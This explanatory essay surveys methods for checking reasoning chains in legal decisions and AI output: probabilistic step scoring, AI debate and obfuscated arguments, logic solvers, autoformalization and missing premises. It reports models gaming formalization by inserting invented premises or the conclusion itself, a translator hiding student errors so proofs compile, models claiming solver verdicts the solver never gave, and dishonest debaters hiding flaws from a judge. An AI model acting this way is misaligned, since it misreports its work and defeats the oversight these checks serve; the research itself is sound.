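Setting a pass mark for each finding does not solve the problem, because a decision can contain many findings that each deserve to pass and still be unlikely to be right about all of them. Pollock discusses a fair lottery with a million tickets, one of which must win. The statement "this ticket will lose" is almost certain for any one ticket, but accepting it for all million contradicts the fact that one will win.

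### Scoring each step from the earlier ones

A checker that reads a whole chain of reasoning at once may detect a bad step and still approve the next one because it follows from the bad one. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) presents ARES, a method designed to prevent this mistake. ARES uses a language model to estimate the probability that a set of premises supports a statement.

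ARES normally takes the facts supplied at the start as true, then goes through the steps in order. The model scores each step using only the premises kept so far. ARES then keeps that step as a premise for later ones with a probability equal to its score, so a step scoring 0.8 is kept about four times out of five. It repeats the process many times and averages the scores.

Considering only the income ground of the allowance decision, suppose the model gives a probability of 0.2 that the deposits make her income 440. The refusal follows with certainty from that figure, but the figure is a premise in only a fifth of the runs. Nothing else on this ground supports refusal, so the refusal scores about 0.2. A checker that assumed her income was 440 would have scored it near 1.

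You et al. prove how many runs the method needs. For a chain of ten steps, 265 runs are enough to bring every score within 0.1 of its long-run average, with 90% confidence. This guarantee covers only random sampling error. If the language model consistently misjudges what follows from what, more runs will not correct the resulting error in the scores.

The researchers compared ARES with several alternatives, including an LLM judge that read the whole chain and marked every step. They used two small models, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. The scores below are macro-F1 percentages. They reflect both missed errors and false alarms and weight good and bad steps equally, so a checker cannot score well by approving every step.

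| Test material | ARES, GPT-4o-mini | LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini | ARES, Qwen3-4B | LLM judge, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRMBench: mathematical derivations | 64.0 | 64.3 | 63.6 | 67.5 |
| DeltaBench: long reasoning chains | 70.8 | 38.1 | 49.8 | 49.4 |
| ClaimTrees: artificial rule-following with a rule removed | 90.3 | 62.8 | 72.3 | 50.2 |
| CaptainCookRecipes: recipes with an ingredient or step removed | 63.3 | 53.0 | 51.7 | 36.6 |

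The paper's headline figure of 72.1% is the average for GPT-4o-mini; the average for Qwen3-4B is about 59%. With both models, the plain judge did slightly better than ARES on the mathematical derivations. On DeltaBench, a simpler method that checked each step against everything before it, good or bad, scored 69.9 with GPT-4o-mini, almost as high as ARES.

ARES had its clearest advantage on the artificial chains, which the researchers built so that one error would spread. In one example, a step used a rule that did not exist, and the next step correctly applied a real rule to that step's result. The LLM judge rejected the first step but approved the second, while ARES rejected both. On artificial chains of up to 50 steps, ARES stayed at 89% or above with GPT-4o-mini, while the other methods fell to between 30% and 40%.

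None of this material was legal text, and much stronger models have replaced the two that the researchers tested. The results still give a good reason to check a long decision in order and to stop relying on any finding that fails the check. Someone must also divide the text into separate claims before ARES can check it, and ARES cannot find an error inside a single claim. One sentence in a legal decision may contain a fact, a rule and an inference, so dividing the text would be a substantial part of the work.

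### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Every method so far depends on someone being able to recognise the faulty step when they reach it. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes arguments for which this fails. The researchers were testing debate, a proposal for supervising AI in which two systems argue opposite sides and a human judge, who knows less than either, picks the winner. In these tests, people played the debaters and argued over physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build an argument that both debaters knew was wrong, although neither could say where the error was. The researchers called these obfuscated arguments.

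A simple example uses RSA-2048, a huge number whose prime factors nobody had found when the example was published. Quick tests can establish that a number has factors without finding them. A dishonest debater claims that RSA-2048 has none, arguing that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these steps is false, but identifying it would require learning where the factors are. The dishonest debater can then keep splitting the ranges until any single range the judge examines will almost certainly contain no factor.

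In formal logic, splitting an argument into more statements can quickly make its flaw hard to find. Someone defending a false statement F can pick an unrelated statement A that is as likely to be true as false, then assert both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these assertions is false, the second if A is true and the first if A is false. Splitting each assertion the same way gives four statements, one of them false. After ten rounds, only one of 1,024 statements is false, and a checker who tests one at random has less than a 0.1% chance of finding it.

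This is the worst case for a chain of reasons, because no two of the 1,024 statements are ever false together. Each statement is more than 99.9% likely to be true, but the probability that all of them are true is zero. Multiplying the probabilities as if the statements were independent would give about 0.37.

Barnes and Christiano found that a judge can't reject obfuscated arguments just for being long and intricate, because honest arguments can look the same. An honest expert may need dozens of steps to explain a physics answer to a layperson, and may be unable to promise that every step is correct. The dishonest opponent can then say that there must be a mistake somewhere, which is what an honest opponent says about an obfuscated argument. Barnes and Christiano thought a judge could learn to distrust the RSA-2048 argument, since searching for factors is an obviously hard way to settle the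 question. But as far as they could tell, they could construct arguments without any such obvious sign of trouble for every physics question they had been studying.

They concluded that an argument deserves trust if it is small enough that a checker would find even a single flaw, or robust enough that its conclusion would survive unless there were many flaws. The allowance decision is small enough because a reviewer can examine all six reasons. A construction award that depends on thousands of entries about delays and costs may not be. If one wrong entry could change the result, a reviewer who samples fifty entries and finds them correct has learned little.

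### Betting on where the flaw is

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a form of debate in which the honest side no longer has to locate the flaw. One AI system, the prover, divides its claim into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, gives a probability for each. The prover then chooses one of the smaller claims and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right. It gains by correctly saying whether the estimate was too high or too low. The chosen claim becomes the subject of the next round, and in the last round a human judges a question simple enough to answer directly.

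Suppose a dishonest prover makes ten claims, one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each claim a 10% chance of being false. The prover can gain only by naming a claim whose probability is badly wrong, and it doesn't know which one that is. The estimator can therefore admit its uncertainty instead of having to find the false claim, as the older rules required.

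The researchers prove that an honest prover can win against any estimator if its argument is stable and the prover can answer every smaller question the argument raises. They also prove that an honest estimator with computing power comparable to a dishonest prover's can keep that prover's average reward low, even when the argument meets neither condition. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem of an earlier version. The error came from how the researchers had defined stability.

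An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts cause only limited doubt about its conclusion. If each smaller answer has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion can change with a probability of at most ρ times ε, where ρ is a fixed number that is lower for more stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of published studies find effective. A quarter of the favourable studies would need serious flaws to overturn that majority, so ρ is 4. In the ten-step chain, where every finding is necessary, ρ is 10, so a 5% doubt about each finding can become a 50% doubt about the conclusion.

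They expect legal arguments to be stable, because courts combine many pieces of uncertain evidence. That is plausible for a finding such as whether a witness was honest, which may rest on a dozen small indications. It is less convincing for a decision that depends on a list of requirements or a single date. In the allowance case, a small correction to her move-in date could decide the residence ground by itself.

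The estimator's computation also rises steeply with q, the number of claims in each round. The bound on it includes a factor of 2^(3q), which is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten. The prover therefore has to divide its argument into a few parts at a time, over more rounds.

The protocol rejects unstable arguments, even honest ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, which makes sense when the alternative is rewarding an AI system for a false answer. In a dispute, however, the wrong party may lose if a correct argument is rejected. The results are also mathematical and concern the training of AI systems, and they limit a dishonest prover's reward only on average over many questions. An operator might use such a protocol to train an AI adjudicator, but a reviewer checking one decision would still need an argument short enough to examine in full,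 or a conclusion that could hold despite several mistakes in the argument.

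## How can a logic solver check a written decision?

A logic solver is a program that determines whether formulas are consistent and whether one follows from others. It applies the same test to every step, whereas a human reviewer who has read thirty findings may let the next one pass because it sounds like the others. The solver can't read English, so the decision must first be formalised, which means translating its sentences into logical formulas. In the research systems described here, a language model does this translation, and most of the problems start at this step.

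The check has three stages:

1. Split the reasons into separate statements, and add the rules and facts they rely on.
2. Translate each statement into a formula.
3. Take the statements in order. For each one, ask the solver whether the earlier statements and the negation of the new one could all be true together.

To check whether a new statement follows from the earlier ones, the solver tests whether the earlier statements and the negation of the new one can all be true together. If they cannot, the new statement follows, which logicians call proof by refutation. If they can, the solver can return a counterexample, a set of values that makes the earlier statements true and the new one false. A second query tests the earlier statements with the new statement itself. If these cannot all be true together, the new statement contradicts the earlier ones. If both combinations are possible, the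 earlier statements neither establish the new one nor rule it out.

### The allowance decision in formulas

The income ground for refusing the allowance needs only a few symbols. Let w be the applicant's weekly wages, d the weekly deposits, i her weekly income, and m her complete months of residence when she applied. Q stands for "she qualifies" and D for "the deposits are income". The arrow means "if … then", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not".

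| Source | Statement | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | She qualifies only if resident for 12 months and earning below 400 | Q → (m ≥ 12 ∧ i < 400) |
| R1 | She had been resident for 13 complete months | m = 13 |
| R2 | Her wages are 380 | w = 380 |
| R3 | Her brother deposits 60 | d = 60 |
| Meaning of "income" | If the deposits are income, they add to her wages | D → i = w + d |
| Meaning of "income" | If they are not, her wages are her whole income | ¬D → i = w |

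R5, the finding that she had not been resident for 12 months, has to be left out because it contradicts R1, and a solver can prove any conclusion from contradictory formulas.

The refusal depends on ¬Q, "she does not qualify". The reviewer therefore adds its negation, Q, and has the solver check whether all seven formulas can be true together. They can, and the solver returns a counterexample in which D is false, her income is 380 and she qualifies. The stated reasons therefore leave open whether she qualifies, though the counterexample does not prove that she does. It also gives the reviewer a specific question to investigate, which is whether the deposits really are income.

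Adding D ("the deposits are income") as a premise makes her income 440. Q requires it to be below 400, so the formulas cannot all be true, and the refusal follows from the premises.

Even this small translation involved choices. The last two formulas assume that she had no other income, which the decision never states. That is harmless here, because other income could only strengthen the case for refusal, and the counterexample works as long as she might have had none. Reversing the arrow in the rule, however, would change "only if" to "if". Meeting both conditions would then guarantee the allowance, but failing them would no longer exclude anyone. Even with D added, the solver would find a counterexample in which she earns 440 and still qualifies, and the reviewer would wrongly conclude that the refusal does not follow.

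### VeriCoT: checking a finished chain

*VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) automates the procedure for a language model's chain of thought. The program works through the chain one step at a time and keeps a growing set of accepted statements. A language model translates each step, reusing symbols from earlier steps where it can and adding new ones otherwise. The solver then checks whether the step contradicts the accepted statements and, if not, whether it follows from them. If the step does neither, the language model proposes supporting premises from the source document or from common sense, and the solver checks again.

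A step that fails receives one of three verdicts:

- **Contradiction:** the accepted statements entail that the step is false.
- **Ungrounded:** the program could not find consistent premises from which the step follows.
- **Untranslatable:** the language model could not express the step in the solver's language.

In the allowance decision, R5 should come back as a contradiction. R4, the finding that her income is 440, should come back as ungrounded, unless the language model supplies "the deposits are income" as common sense. As published, the algorithm keeps an ungrounded step among the accepted statements, so later steps can pass by relying on it. The chain as a whole still fails, but a reviewer should not assume that the steps marked as passing are well supported.

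Feng and colleagues illustrate the loop with Charlie, who was born in 2005. One step states that Charlie is at most 18 in 2023. The solver has no built-in definition of age, so the language model adds a premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year. The paper says that if the step had stated "at most 15", the program would have reported a contradiction. That is wrong for the formula given. The verdict should be ungrounded, because the premise only limits Charlie's age to at most 18, and he could be 15. To find a contradiction, the solver would also need a premise that someone born in 2005 is at least 17 in 2023. A human reader would fill that in, but the solver uses only what the formulas contain.

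### What a pass or a failure is worth

The researchers tested VeriCoT on three sets of questions. SARA covers how sections of United States tax law apply to short invented cases, ProofWriter consists of artificial puzzles with explicit facts and rules, and BioASQ contains biomedical questions with research abstracts as the source. The last column of this table is calculated from the published figures.

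| Questions | All answers correct | Chains that passed | Correct answers among passes | Correct answers among failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARA | 80.0% | 15.2% | 87.0% | 79% |
| ProofWriter | 75.8% | 45.2% | 94.1% | 61% |
| BioASQ | 81.4% | 25.3% | 84.3% | 80% |

For SARA, 80.0 of every 100 chains have correct answers. Of the 15.2 that pass, 87.0%, or 13.2, have correct answers. The other 66.8 correct answers are among the 84.8 chains that fail, so 79% of failing chains have correct answers.

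A failed check is therefore weak evidence of a wrong outcome. On SARA, about 90% of the chains with wrong answers failed, but so did about 83% of those with correct answers. A pass was not much more informative. Only about 56 of the 367 chains passed, so the gap between 87% and 79% could be chance. A pass was much more informative on ProofWriter, whose sentences are easy to translate.

These figures compare the verdicts with the answers, not with a human expert's view of each step. Some correct answers must have come with defective reasons, and the program was right to fail those. Others failed over something that did not matter. In one tax case, the chain included an aside that there "might be jurisdictional implications". The program could not translate a mere possibility, so the chain failed, but it passed once the model deleted the aside. In a ProofWriter puzzle, the chain reached the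 correct conclusion but included an unsupported and unnecessary claim that no other animal ate anything.

When a step fails in this way, a reviewer can remove it and use the solver to check whether the conclusion still follows from the rest, much as a court decides whether an error was harmless. This takes seconds once the formulas exist.

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, released in 2024, wrote and translated these chains, so the pass rates are a poor guide to current systems. When Feng and colleagues showed the model VeriCoT's error report and let it revise, its pass rate on SARA rose from 15.2% to 25.2%, but its accuracy rose only from 80.0% to 81.4%. An AI adjudicator with access to the checker could likewise learn to write reasons that pass its checks while reaching much the same outcomes.

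### LogicTrack: checking while the model writes

VeriCoT checks a chain after the model has finished it, when later steps may already depend on a bad one. *LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) checks each step as the model writes it. The model must divide the step into the facts it uses, any background assumptions, and a conclusion. A solver tests whether the conclusion follows, and a language model judges whether the facts and assumptions are acceptable. The program combines the results into a score, and if it is below 0.8, the model must rewrite the step with a short note on what went wrong.

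The researchers tried this with seven models on eight sets of questions, including SARA and FOLIO. FOLIO is a set of logic problems that people wrote in fairly natural English. The table gives the results for four of the models, without and then with LogicTrack. "Unverified" is the average percentage of steps in a chain that did not pass.

| Model | SARA: correct | SARA: unverified | FOLIO: correct | FOLIO: unverified |
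|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.3 → 73.2 | 32.6 → 10.8 | 69.0 → 74.1 | 34.7 → 19.8 |
| GPT-5-nano | 59.9 → 68.8 | 37.7 → 20.2 | 71.7 → 73.3 | 38.8 → 31.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 77.9 → 77.2 | 55.0 → 68.4 | 79.3 → 77.6 | 75.6 → 27.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.9 → 63.6 | 39.1 → 9.9 | 48.3 → 45.7 | 41.9 → 17.5 |

Accuracy rose for five of the seven models on SARA and for four on FOLIO. Gemini did slightly worse on SARA's tax questions, and more of its steps failed. On FOLIO, far more of Llama's steps passed but fewer of its answers were right, so a higher pass rate doesn't always mean more correct answers. All seven models are small or older. GPT-4o-mini did the translating for all of them, so the figures partly measure how well it translates.

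If a step still fails after two retries, LogicTrack accepts the best-scoring attempt and moves on so that it can finish. The finished text doesn't show which steps failed, so an operator who uses such a system should give the reviewer the log of which steps passed and which ran out of retries.

### Do the correct steps add up to the conclusion?

A decision's statements can all be correct and still not establish its outcome. In Lambeth council's treatment of the autistic girl, each team may have been right about its own criteria, but nobody decided whether she needed care. *Beyond Correctness* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a check for this fault called multi-step automatic theorem proving. GPT-4o translates the premises, steps and conclusion together into formal logic, and a theorem prover called Vampire labels each step true, false or unknown, given the premises. The program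 then collects the true steps that add something new and tests whether those steps alone prove the conclusion.

In one puzzle, GPT-3.5 had to decide whether Fiona was not big. It produced true statements showing that Anne was big, then gave the right answer about Fiona. Checking each step separately would have found no error, but the reasoning failed the test of the whole chain because the statements about Anne didn't support the answer about Fiona.

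The researchers ran the program on 10,830 responses from ten models and labelled the steps in 600 of these by hand. Compared with the hand labels, the program's labels had a macro-F1 (the measure also used in the tests of ARES) of 94% and 91% on two sets of artificial puzzles and 84% on FOLIO. Two language models scored far lower when simply asked to judge the steps.

However, the FOLIO score excludes about 32% of responses, because three attempts at translation failed to produce formulas that both ran and agreed with the known answer. The figure was about 1% on the artificial puzzles. Some of FOLIO's official answers were wrong, but Zheng and colleagues attribute most failures to translation. GPT-4o left out facts when a sentence contained several, confused "either … or" with plain "or", and used two different symbols for the same thing.

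The program also used the known answer to decide when to translate again. A reviewer of a live dispute doesn't know the correct answer in advance, so a bad translation that runs without errors would go to the prover uncorrected.

### A correct proof of the wrong sentence

Translating sentences into formulas is the weak point of every system described so far. The solver can prove that one formula follows from others, but its output doesn't show whether the formulas mean the same thing as the original sentences.

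The table above translates "resident" in the allowance rule as the number of months since the applicant moved in, which is 13. If she spent three of those months abroad caring for a parent, and the regulations do not count long absences, she would have about ten months of residence and would fail the test. The solver would still produce a valid proof that she meets it, because m = 13 satisfies m ≥ 12. Its result does not depend on what the word "resident" means.

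A term can be hard to formalise even when the law defines it. *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles* (2025) finds this with "driving time" in a traffic regulation, although the regulation's definition looks clear. Time causes trouble in other rules too. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that when a language model from January 2024 translated four rules into code, three of the translations ran and looked plausible but were wrong. The model left time out unless the researchers explicitly required it. A translation of the allowance rule with the same error would omit "at the date of application", so someone who completed the 12 months only after applying would pass.

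*FaithformBench* (2026), a test of translation in mathematics, divides mistranslations into "error induction", in which a valid step becomes a false formula, and "silent correction", in which an invalid step becomes a true one. Silent correction is worse because it hides the fault the reviewer is looking for, while error induction wastes the reviewer's time on a sound step. For example, if a translator reads R3 and R4 and adds to the formulas the seemingly obvious assumption that the deposits are income, the solver will approve R4.

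There is evidence that translation into formal logic misrepresents bad reasoning more often than good reasoning. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that checks students' mathematical proofs by translating them into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Experts judged that it had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect steps (19%). Often, a faithful translation of a student's mistake would not compile, and the language model changed the formula until it did, which removed the mistake. The model did this even though it had been instructed to preserve the student's meaning when the student was wrong.

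Language models also sometimes add whatever a proof needs. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 303 logic problems. When one model translated a problem and proved it in a single pass, the researchers found no systematic cheating, and the models usually reported failure rather than forcing a proof. But when the researchers separated the two stages and fixed the translation before the proof began, GPT-5 added invented premises in 107 of 909 runs. In 59 of the 105 cases that the researchers classified, it had inserted the conclusion as a premise.

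Comparing the formulas before and after the proof exposes that kind of addition, but not DeepSeek-R1's mistranslations, because the model made them at the start and then reasoned consistently from them. In one problem it translated a design "by Max" as a design that Max adores, and a language model acting as judge missed the change.

### How often translation goes wrong on legal text

Accuracy is much lower on real contracts than on logic puzzles. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether clauses from confidentiality agreements entailed a given statement, contradicted it or did neither. Five language models translated the clauses into logic, and the solver Z3 computed the answers. Accuracy ranged from 42% with Llama 3.1 8B to 75% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Always answering "neither" would have scored 48%, higher than two of the five models. Some translations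 included premises that were not in the clauses. For example, one model added obligations that survive the end of the agreement to a clause about returning materials on request.

Checking is difficult partly because lawyers accept inferences that are not logically valid. One clause allows the recipient to use information "solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed". The original dataset labelled this as entailing that the recipient may use it only for purposes stated in the agreement. Strictly, that follows only if the agreement states the purpose of disclosure. When the researchers relabelled the examples by the strict standard, they moved 71 from "entailed" to "neither". Their two annotators agreed on only 81% of labels, and they disagreed mostly about whether a statement needed an extra assumption. A solver will therefore reject many steps that a competent lawyer would accept, and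 the reviewer has to decide whether the missing assumption is harmless, as it often is, or disputed, as with the brother's deposits.

Wang and colleagues also asked the models to apply the solver's reasoning themselves and report a verdict. In at least 15% of cases, each model reported a definite result that the real solver did not support. A reviewer should therefore ask for the solver's own output rather than accept a language model's statement that it ran the check.

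The newest results come from tax forms and include much stronger models. Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law And Order*, had language models turn United States tax forms and their instructions into a program, then tested the program on returns that accountants had prepared. These are the results for a single pass, with no corrections:

| Model | Lines of the returns correct | Whole returns correct |
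|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 99.3% | 95.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 93.9% | 55.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 90.8% | 62.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89.3% | 52.5% |

Small error rates on single lines produced many wrong returns, because each line of a tax form feeds into others.

The researchers then let the models correct their programs against a separate set of worked returns. GPT-6 reached 100%. With ordinary debugging, Claude Opus 5.5 reached 95% and Claude Fable 5.1 reached 92.5%. Both did worse with the more targeted repair method that the paper proposes. So the best models can now translate concrete, arithmetical rules very accurately when they have worked examples to test against. But tax forms are an easy case, because their instructions are written for ordinary taxpayers and need much less interpretation than a statute. Few areas of adjudication also have worked examples that give the right value for every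 intermediate finding.

An authority that applies one rule to thousands of claims could still use this approach. Its lawyers could approve a translation of the rule once and test it on past cases. Each new decision would then need only its facts and reasoning steps translated.

### Ways to catch a mistranslation

A reviewer who has no worked examples can compare translations with each other. Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, had nine language models formalise ten provisions of European Union law, then used a solver to search for cases where two translations would give different results. About half of the pairs that were similar enough to compare gave different results in at least one case. Two translations could share most of their structure and still give different results in many cases.

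The program turns such disagreements into short stories that a lawyer can judge. One story was about a system for sale to police forces that infers race from faces. Four translations of the EU's AI Act prohibited it and four allowed it, depending on whether the exception for law enforcement covers only lawfully acquired data. The European Commission and a civil-society group read that exception differently, so the disagreement reflected a real ambiguity. Another disagreement arose because one model mistakenly required both of two conditions when either was enough.

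For the allowance rule, the same method could produce a story about an applicant who moved in 13 months ago and spent three of those months abroad. An official who knows the regulations could settle that case in a minute. But the method works only if at least one translation treats absences differently from the others. Vernie and Grabmair note that it can't detect errors shared by all the translations, and they found that two of the models made the same error in the provision where one had misread the conditions.

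*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) describes a method that needs only one model. The model translates a rule into a formula, the formula back into English, and that English into a second formula. A solver then checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. The researchers tested this on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. A separate language model compared the English versions and found changes in meaning 1.4 to 2.5 times as often in rules that failed the check as in rules that passed.

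The researchers acknowledge that agreement is not proof, because a wrong formula can come through the round trip unchanged. For example, "resident for 12 months" might be translated into a formula that counts the months since someone moved in, then into English as "moved in at least 12 months ago", then back into the same formula. A reviewer who cannot read formulas can still compare the English version with the original rule and ask why it ignores absences.

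### Words that leave the decision to judgment

Even with better translation, a solver will not be able to handle every legal question. Legislators deliberately use words like "reasonable" and "fair" so that the decision-maker can respond to circumstances nobody listed in advance. Linna and Linna argue that such terms cannot be broken down into well-defined factors, so no complete formula exists for them.

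A translator can still give such a word a symbol and leave it undefined. In the allowance decision, "her account is not credible" can enter as a bare premise. The solver can then work out what follows from it and report, for instance, that disbelieving her does not by itself make the deposits income. It cannot determine whether her silence justified the disbelief. Someone would have to write a rule connecting the two, and the choice of rule would decide the result. The rule "Anyone who does not answer a letter is not credible" would make R6 valid, but no sensible official would accept that rule.

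*Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes a more modest use of formal checks for decisions where the law requires balancing several interests. A program can verify that the reasons address each interest and that any deductive links between the steps are valid, while a person does the balancing. This would catch an omission, but not a case where the decision-maker mentions every interest and weighs them absurdly.

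Discretion also changes what a failed proof means. Suppose the rules also let the authority pay an applicant who earns over the limit if refusal would cause hardship. For an applicant who earns 440 and would suffer hardship, the rules permit both payment and refusal, so the solver will correctly report that neither outcome follows. A reviewer should not call the refusal a non sequitur for that reason. But if the decision accepts that she would suffer hardship and then says the authority must refuse her because of her income, the solver can report a contradiction, because the rules allow the authority to pay her.

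## How are unstated premises found and judged?

A solver can show that a step has a gap, but someone has to propose the premise that would fill it. For the allowance decision, the reviewer did this while writing the formulas, by including the symbol D for "the deposits are income". In a longer decision, nobody knows in advance which premises are missing, and there will be many because a decision that spelled out every assumption would be unreadable. Most omissions are harmless, so the reviewer needs a way to find the few that determine the outcome.

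### Arguments with a missing premise

Logicians call an argument that leaves out a premise or its conclusion an enthymeme. Hitchcock (1985), in *Enthymematic Arguments*, points out that ordinary arguments rarely entail their conclusions as stated. Some only aim to make the conclusion likely, and some are non sequiturs. The rest are enthymemes, whose conclusions follow only when we add something the arguer took for granted.

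Hitchcock found that asking what the writer had in mind failed to identify an unstated premise even when the reasoning was his own. He once concluded that a house would be easy to find because it was just off the main road, and he was not aware of having left anything out.

We could also define an enthymeme as any argument that becomes valid when we add a premise. This definition covers every argument, because we can always add "if these premises are true, then the conclusion is true", which Hitchcock calls the argument's associated conditional. With that premise added, even "Two plus two equals four, so Ulan Bator is the capital of Outer Mongolia" becomes valid.

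*The Case of the Missing Premise* (Levi, 1995) discusses the argument that Benny is guilty because he confessed. Adding "If Benny confessed then Benny is guilty" makes the argument valid, but Levi calls this "little more than a question begging assurance" that something can fill the gap. The added premise doesn't help a reviewer see what to investigate, such as whether someone pressured Benny into confessing.

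For R4, the associated conditional is "if her payslips show 380 a week and her brother deposits 60, then her income is 440". In standard logic, an "if … then" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. This one would therefore be true even if the deposits repaid a loan and she earned the other 60 a week from a second job, so its truth doesn't show that the deposits have anything to do with her income.

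The associated conditional, "if the stated premises are true, then so is the conclusion", is the weakest premise that closes the gap. Let P be the stated premises, C the conclusion and X a candidate premise. X closes the gap if P and X together entail C, which is equivalent to X entailing "if P, then C". Every premise that closes the gap therefore entails the conditional, and if the conditional is false, so are all of those premises.

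A reviewer who always added whatever premise would make an argument valid would never find a non sequitur. The philosopher Trudy Govier makes this objection in *The Problem of Missing Premises*, arguing that if we complete every argument until it is valid, all arguments become equally good as logic and can differ only in whether their premises are true.

Hitchcock suggests that an argument is a non sequitur if the only way to show that its associated conditional is true is to show that its conclusion is true. The argument from the sum to Ulan Bator is a non sequitur by this test, because nobody could connect the two without first looking up the capital. R4 is different, because the brother could explain why he makes the payments before anyone works out the applicant's total income.

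### Broad and narrow candidates

At least three more informative premises would close the gap in R4, given the arithmetic and the assumption that she had no other income.

| Candidate premise | What would support it | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| All deposits are income. | A rule with no exceptions | One shop refund, or one transfer from her own savings |
| Regular deposits from relatives are income. | A rule about family payments | One relative who is repaying a loan |
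| These deposits are income. | Evidence of why the brother pays her | Proof that he is repaying a loan |

A solver would accept all three premises, so its result can't help the reviewer choose between them. Because these deposits are regular and come from a relative, the first premise entails the second, and the second entails the third. Broader premises are easier to refute.

Hitchcock argues that an enthymeme assumes the most general plausible version of its associated conditional. For R4, that would be something like the second candidate. Govier objects that general premises may go well beyond what the arguer was committed to, so it can be unfair to attack an argument through them. For example, the authority could be right about these deposits even though shop refunds are not income.

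The reviewer should therefore use the narrow premise to decide whether this refusal follows. The broader premise is useful for auditing other claims. If an AI adjudicator that handles thousands of claims counts this brother's deposits as income without evidence of why he makes them, it may be treating every relative's deposits the same way. That would amount to an unpublished rule, and an auditor could look for it in other files.

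### How generous should the reviewer be?

Philosophers often recommend the principle of charity. In the version Jacquette (1996) defends, a critic should rebuild an incomplete argument as the most compelling valid inference it might express, before judging it.

Adding a premise to strengthen an argument makes sense when the goal is to learn whether a philosopher's conclusion could be true, because refuting a badly worded version settles very little. An auditor, however, wants to know whether a decision gave an applicant adequate reasons, and a reviewer who improves those reasons is no longer checking the ones the applicant received. The addition also disadvantages the applicant, who disputes the added premise.

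Govier warns that a reconstruction can seem clear and cogent without accurately representing the original. Paglieri and Woods (2010), in *Enthymemes*, give more weight to parsimony than to charity when restoring what an argument left out. In an audit, parsimony would mean adding only what the step needs.

But a reviewer with no charity at all would never finish adding premises. Govier tries to make two short inferences about Voltaire and the history of common sense strictly valid without using the associated conditional. She adds premises such as "what seems obvious depends upon our common-sense", and the argument may still have gaps after several of these. The reviewer should be generous about what words mean and about facts everyone accepts, and strict about anything the parties dispute.

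### Recovering premises automatically

Language models can quickly propose missing premises. VeriCoT uses one for any step that its solver can neither prove nor refute. The program discards any proposed premise that contradicts the accepted statements, combines the rest, and runs the solver again. An LLM judge can then grade the premises.

When Feng and colleagues switched off premise generation, only 0.6% of the chains on SARA's tax questions passed (about two of 367), compared with 15.2% when it was on. After premises were generated, the judge assessed whether those attributed to the source came from it, whether common-sense premises were acceptable, and whether the step needed them.

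| Judge's finding | SARA: tax law | BioASQ: biomedical | ProofWriter: puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual premises grounded in the source | 93.5% | 87.3% | 96.4% |
| Common-sense premises acceptable | 83.9% | 93.0% | 90.5% |
| Common-sense premises necessary | 77.0% | 81.1% | 77.4% |

On the tax questions, the judge rejected about one in six common-sense premises and found nearly one in four unnecessary. If a chain of reasoning needed four such premises, and each independently had an 83.9% chance of being acceptable, all four would be acceptable only about half the time.

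Language models both wrote and graded these premises, so the percentages measure agreement between models. A belief that leads one model to generate "regular deposits are income" could lead another to rate it acceptable.

The consistency filter is also limited because the translation can settle a disputed fact before the check begins. The case file records only the applicant's statement that the deposits repay a loan. She might be wrong or lying, so her statement is logically consistent with the deposits being income. The filter would therefore keep the premise "the deposits are income", and the solver would report that R4 follows. If the translator instead entered the loan as a fact, and the rules excluded loan repayments, the filter would discard the same premise.

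Recovering an unstated premise can expose a fault in the reasoning as well as repair one. One BioASQ reasoning chain was about delivering drugs through certain channels in cell membranes. According to one step, the channels pass molecules of up to 1,000 daltons (a unit of molecular mass). According to a later step, they are permeable to very large therapeutic molecules. VeriCoT added the common-sense premise that such molecules weigh more than 1,000 daltons, and the solver then found a contradiction.

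### A valid reconstruction can still be a bad one

*Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (Ryu, Chu and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that rewrites an argument as a list of premises that entail its conclusion. The program can complete an inductive argument with the trivial repair, which adds the premise "if these premises are true, then the conclusion is true".

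The team's earlier program produced only valid reconstructions, but an LLM judge preferred them to the new program's in only 21.4% of the comparisons that did not end in a tie. GPT-5.2, working from a prompt alone at its highest reasoning setting, produced valid reconstructions 80.8% of the time but won 48.8% of its comparisons with the new program. A human expert agreed with the judge on 89.2% of a sample of 120 comparisons.

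While developing the new program, the researchers used GPT-5.2 to count the faults that a single broad quality check had missed. It found misrepresented premises in 44.2% of reconstructions, unnecessary premises in 48.3% and missing essential premises in 20.0%. Some misrepresented premises were overgeneralised, for example from "this medicine reduces cold symptoms" to "all medicines reduce cold symptoms". A reviewer who relied on these reconstructions could reject a decision because of a premise it never needed.

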